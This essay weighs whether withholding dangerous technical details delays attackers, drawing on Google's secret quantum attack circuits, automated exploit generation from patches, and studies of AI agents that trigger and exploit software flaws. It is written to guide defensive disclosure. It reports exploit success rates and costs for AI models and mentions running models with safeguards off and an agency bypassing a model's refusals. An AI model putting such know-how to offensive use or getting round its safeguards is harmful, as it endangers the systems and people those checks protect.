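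Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who found the improvement, writes in his blog post *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that about a year earlier he had discovered how to carry out such attacks with a tenth of the resources. He intended to publish the details, as he had done before, but this time he met objections. He thought it unlikely, but possible, that a quantum computer capable of the attack would exist within years. If so, some companies, especially hardware makers, might not replace their cryptography in time, and the details could help attackers more than defenders. The proof was a compromise between publishing the details and withholding them.

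Babbush and colleagues argued publicly for withholding the circuits but publishing the size of computer an attack would need, because people who overestimate it may put off replacing vulnerable systems. They justified withholding the circuits by citing the practice of keeping a software flaw secret until the vendor has repaired it. Such embargoes usually last a few months, but researchers often extend them for flaws that are hard to fix, such as hardware flaws. Because replacing the cryptography in a whole industry is very hard, Babbush and colleagues considered continued secrecy consistent with this practice. Babbush and Neven urged other research teams to withhold circuits too.

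The comparison has a weakness. An embargo works when the vendor can repair the flaw before anyone else finds it. A flaw that is harder to repair has to stay secret for longer, but is no harder to discover.

On 1 June, André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French computing institute Inria, released *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026), which contains circuits for the attack step that Google's proof covered.

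| | Google, fewer qubits | Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | Google, fewer operations | Schrottenloher, fewer operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical qubits for one step | 1,175 | 1,192 | 1,425 | 1,446 |
| Expensive operations for one step | 2.69 million | 2.39 million | 2.10 million | 1.86 million |
| Logical qubits for the whole attack | About 1,191 | About 1,208 | About 1,441 | About 1,462 |
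| Expensive operations for the whole attack | About 81 million | About 72 million | About 64 million | About 58 million |

His circuits need about 1.5 per cent more qubits than Google's, but the whole attack takes about 10 per cent fewer resource-intensive operations. He tested them on 10,000 random inputs, simulating blocks of arithmetic instead of individual operations to save time. He also published the code, so anyone can inspect the design, which nobody outside Google could do before.

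Schrottenloher got the main idea from the Google team's own earlier work. The part of the step that takes the most computation is a multiplication that overwrites one of the numbers it multiplies. Four months before the proof, the team had published a paper on a different quantum algorithm that included a way to do such multiplications in less space. The technique splits Euclid's algorithm, a procedure for dividing in this kind of arithmetic, into two passes. The first pass records every choice it makes as a string of bits, and the second follows that record to compute the answer. The earlier paper had applied this to polynomials. Schrottenloher adapted it to whole numbers and added shortcuts for the prime used in Bitcoin's curve.

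He found the overall structure in the paper that accompanied the proof. Babbush and colleagues had stated which version of Shor's algorithm they used and how many steps it took. Their published totals also gave him a target to measure his own designs against.

This didn't surprise Gidney, because he and his colleagues had known that a reader could work out the circuits by combining their earlier papers, and they hadn't expected the secret to last the year.

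### Gidney's reasons against secrecy

Gidney thought the secret would have come out soon even without those earlier papers, and he gave three reasons.

One is attention. Announcing a solution and refusing to share it tends to make people look for it. Quantum computing is such a small field that wide publicity could multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. He mentioned that, as a direct result of Google's paper, people were setting up a public challenge on the same step of the attack. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) describes an open competition to make the circuit for that step use as few resources as possible. A private report to an agency attracts far fewer people, though they may be unusually capable.

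Another reason is that knowing a solution exists can be enough to find it. Gidney's example is George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. People who know an answer exists don't give up early, and they know the problem is worth their time. Bostrom called this an idea hazard.

The remaining reason is that a proof reveals to everyone who has the secret, and therefore whom to threaten for it. Gidney wrote that if large quantum computers already existed, it would be idiotic to announce that you alone knew how to make attacks need far fewer resources. An agency can apply gentler pressure, such as making disclosure a condition of a contract. If a redacted report numbers its removals, the agency can even see what to ask for. But the developer can refuse a request, and will at least learn from it that the agency wants the method.

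Gidney concluded that the proof had negligible benefits and many drawbacks, and wrote, "We should just publish openly." Ivezic (2026) agreed in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, reasoning that security teams could now check the estimates themselves. His consultancy sells help with replacing vulnerable cryptography, so he benefits when customers take those estimates seriously. Schrottenloher considered a full discussion of Google's arguments outside the scope of his paper and followed the field's custom of making results reproducible.

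Gidney's conclusion suits an attack that nobody can carry out yet. His reasons show that secrets may not last long, but the invented exploit works today, and two months of secrecy could cover much of the time the vendor needs to fix the flaw.

### How far the case generalises

The Google case is a single example from a small, open field, and several things made the reconstruction unusually fast. The team had already published the key idea. Schrottenloher, a leading specialist, had released a paper on the same problem with Chevignard and Fouque six weeks before Google's paper came out, *Reducing the Number of Qubits in Quantum Discrete Logarithms on Elliptic Curves* (2026). He could also check his progress against exact figures.

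A developer's harness may hold out longer if it depends on expertise in industrial systems that nobody has written down.

But 63 days is only the time until somebody published. An intelligence agency that rebuilt the circuits in April would have had no reason to say so. The delay could have been shorter for an agency with good specialists, and outsiders will probably never find out.

### Rebuilding an exploit from a repair or a notice

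A withheld exploit is also at risk of being worked out once the vendor releases a fix. Someone can compare the old program with the new one, see what changed, and work backwards to the flaw.

In 2008, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues automated part of the work of deriving an attack from a software patch. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, they generated an attack input for each of five Microsoft programs from its patch, usually within minutes and once in under 30 seconds. Microsoft's update service took about a day to reach 80 per cent of computers, so they argued that anyone who receives a patch early should be assumed to have a working attack. Their technique covered only patches that add a missing check on a program's input.

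Brumley and colleagues also used "exploit" broadly, for any input that makes a program violate a safety rule, even if the program only crashes. Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) called their paper overstated for this reason. A working exploit takes many steps, and they had automated one of them.

The distinction between triggering a flaw and exploiting it also matters for AI systems. AI agents now routinely trigger flaws, making programs fail, but they much less often exploit those failures to gain something, such as control of the computer.

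*Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent only the repair for each of 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent had to trigger each flaw but didn't have to build a full exploit. It succeeded on more than half of them, and did as well on flaws reported after the model's training data ended, so its success couldn't have come only from memorized attacks. *FORGE* (2026) started from entries in the public catalogue of known flaws and attacked small applications generated for the purpose. Wijayadi and colleagues set the hardest of the three tasks, because their agents received real programs in compiled form, without source code or any description of the flaw.

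| Study | Starting material | Flaws triggered | Flaws fully exploited | Average per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues | The repair and the source code | 56 of 100 | Not tested | 19 minutes, $4 |
| *FORGE* | A catalogue entry | 409 of 603 | 33 of 603 | $1.50 |
| Wijayadi and colleagues, best agent | Old and repaired programs, compiled | 88 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 2.1 hours, $28 |

Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better at full exploitation, though on different material. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave it a list of 100 known Linux flaws. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. The researchers also wrote that a patch guides readers to the bug it fixes.

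A public description can also be enough to work out how to trigger a flaw. The system in *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (2026) worked from the short descriptions in the public catalogue and reproduced 83 per cent of the flaws in one collection and 54 per cent in another. Such figures depend on strict checking. In choosing a model to write exploits, *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) had to reject attempts that relied on fake ones.

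Flaws in real devices are harder to reproduce. *ReproBench* (2026) tested whether five models could reproduce 30 flaws from scratch, including finding the affected device software. Even counting the best of three attempts, only 11 of the 150 combinations of model and flaw came close to full marks on a real target. The models often got stuck because they couldn't obtain the software. This would slow an agency down less, because it can usually buy the product.

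The protections that vendors build into programs help too. When Wijayadi and colleagues switched on the standard ones for the 20 programs their best agent had exploited, the agent succeeded on only two. Chance and technical problems caused some of that drop, so the protections may be less effective than they appear.

The same study also tested how much the repair itself reveals. On 20 of the programs, the agent triggered the flaw 11 times without the repaired version and 18 times with it. Full exploits rose from two to five, which could be chance. In a separate comparison on 50 programs, adding a written description of the flaw to the two versions didn't help the best agent, which exploited 12 without the description and 10 with it. So once the repair is public, careful wording in the developer's report probably protects very little.

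Before the flaw is repaired, wording matters much more. Catalogue entries usually name the product and the type of flaw, and the invented redacted report contains neither. An agency would have to find out which remote-access product the developer meant, or search several products for flaws.

### What access to the model changes

An agency that has the model can do its own elicitation. If the developer withholds its harness, this only delays the agency by the time it takes to build another.

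Working out a withheld method sometimes takes very little. Carlini and colleagues reported that Anthropic staff with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for a certain kind of exploit in the evening and had a complete, working one the next morning. The team's usual harness for finding flaws was an isolated computer, a widely available coding tool and a one-paragraph prompt. A method that can be worked out this easily isn't worth withholding from someone who has the model.

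A better model can help an attacker more than a better method. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to exploit a set of flaws it had found in the Firefox browser. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in the same experiment.

Elicitation also involves spending more money. The best agent in *CyberBinGym* exploited none of 20 programs with the model's reasoning switched off and five with reasoning at its maximum, while the average cost rose from about $2 to $31. An agency can change the reasoning setting without the developer's help.

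The invented harness would take longer to replace. The six weeks that the developer needed are a reasonable guess for the delay, but it could be shorter. An agency's engineers would know from the report that a purpose-built harness works, so they might skip some dead ends. They might also know more about industrial networks than the developer's staff.

The engineers also need a model that doesn't refuse. Wijayadi and colleagues ran their main tests through trusted-access programmes with the safeguards off. With its planned safeguards on, the invented model refused every time, so an agency with only the public version would first need to bypass them. The voluntary federal framework allows up to 30 days of early access, less than the six weeks the harness took. But an agency could finish the harness on a different model, or keep its access longer under a separate contract.

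An agency with access to a model might also find a substitute for the withheld exploit. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD. It found a serious flaw and several dozen other problems, for less than $20,000 in total. At that price, searching ten remote-access products would cost about $200,000, which a large agency could easily afford. The cost might be higher, because OpenBSD's source code is public and most commercial products' isn't. The agency also might not find the same two flaws, but other exploitable flaws would be enough.

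A developer that withholds its harness should therefore consider the access agreement as carefully as the report. The agreement can set an end date, keep the model on the developer's computers, and limit the agency to measuring risks. If the agency has permanent, unrestricted use of the model, withholding the harness gains the developer a few weeks but makes the finding harder to check.

### A simple model of the delay

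The developer can estimate what withholding achieves by comparing two periods, both counted from the day the agency receives the report. Let T be the number of days the agency needs to rebuild the method, and R the number of days until a repair stops it from working. The attack is then usable for:

exposed days = R − T, or zero if T is greater than R

If T exceeds R, the agency gets the method too late to use it, and withholding protects fully. If T is Google's 63 days and R is the usual 90-day deadline, the agency could use the method for the last 27 days. Sending the method with the report would have made T zero and left all 90 days exposed, so withholding it protects 63 of the 90 days, or 70 per cent.

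The 63-day figure comes from a very different kind of secret and is only an illustration. If the agency needed two weeks, 76 days would stay exposed, but if it needed four months, none would.

For the water utility finding, R runs until most utilities have installed the repair. Suppose the vendor releases the repair on day 90 and most utilities have installed it by day 180. Once the repair is out, the agency can work backwards from it, as can anyone else. To be cautious, the developer could assume that this takes one day. With F for the day of the release and p for the days needed to rebuild the exploit from the repair, the formula becomes:

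exposed days = R − (the smaller of T and F + p)

If the agency rebuilds the exploit on its own in 63 days, utilities are exposed for 117 days (180 − 63). If it would have needed a year, it can instead work out the exploit from the repair on day 91, which still leaves utilities exposed for 89 days. Keeping more of the report secret can't reduce those 89 days, but getting utilities to install the repair a month sooner would cut them by a month.

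The one-day assumption is pessimistic, since the best agent in *CyberBinGym* exploited only a fifth of the programs. But repairs are often installed late. According to Pu and colleagues, a repair to the Linux kernel often takes dozens of days to reach the versions that people use, and some take more than half a year.

No vendor can repair the harness, so it has no R, and withholding it gains only T days. The delay can still be useful if defenders act during it. For example, the developer's safeguards staff could use the six weeks to improve the model's refusals.

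| Withheld part of the invented finding | How the agency could get it | Assumed time | When the danger ends | Days gained by withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | Searches likely products, or studies the repair once it is out | 63 days, and at most 91 | Day 180, when most utilities have installed the repair | 63 to 91 |
| Harness | Builds its own, using a model without safeguards | 42 days | No repair exists | 42 |
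| Product's name | Combines clues in the report | 1 day if the report is careless | Day 180 | As few as 1 |

The rows aren't independent. If a careless clue lets an agency learn the product's name on the first day, the agency also needs less time to find the exploit, because it can search one product instead of ten.

### Trying to rebuild the method before sending the report

Before sending the report, the developer can estimate T by asking a skilled outsider to rebuild the method from the draft.

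The outsider should be a security specialist who had no part in the test. The developer gives this person everything the agency will have: the draft, the notice about the repair, the developer's published papers and the same access to the model. The papers are important because Google's own publications revealed its circuits. The specialist gets ten working days to name the product, build a working harness and write an exploit, and notes which sentence in the draft helped with each step.

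A second specialist attempts the same task without the draft or the notice, just as Wijayadi and colleagues tested their agent with and without the repair. If both succeed, the draft probably isn't the main problem, and the developer should press for a faster repair or tighten the agency's access to the model rather than rely on rewriting the draft. If only the specialist with the draft succeeds, the notes show which sentences to change. With just one person in each role, a difference in skill could also explain the result, so the developer should read the notes before drawing conclusions.

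The developer learns less from failure than from success. If both specialists fail, the developer knows only that one good person probably needs more than ten days to work out the method. Further attempts might succeed. In *CyberBinGym*, the best agent exploited about 12 per cent of 20 programs with one attempt at each and 25 per cent with three. An agency can also assign more people for longer.

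The developer can add cheap attempts by giving the draft to its own model with the safeguards off. Attempts in *CyberBinGym* cost $28 on average, and at that price a hundred would cost $2,800.

Specialists who work out the attack create another copy of it, so they, like an outside reviewer, should work on the developer's isolated computers and take nothing away. If they find new flaws, the developer should report those to the vendor too.

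Suppose the specialist with the invented draft identifies the product on the first afternoon. The draft says the vendor will release its fix on 1 June, and only one maker of remote-access software has announced an update for that day. The developer changes the date to "this summer" in both the report and the notice. It then gives the new version to a different specialist, because the first already knows the answer.
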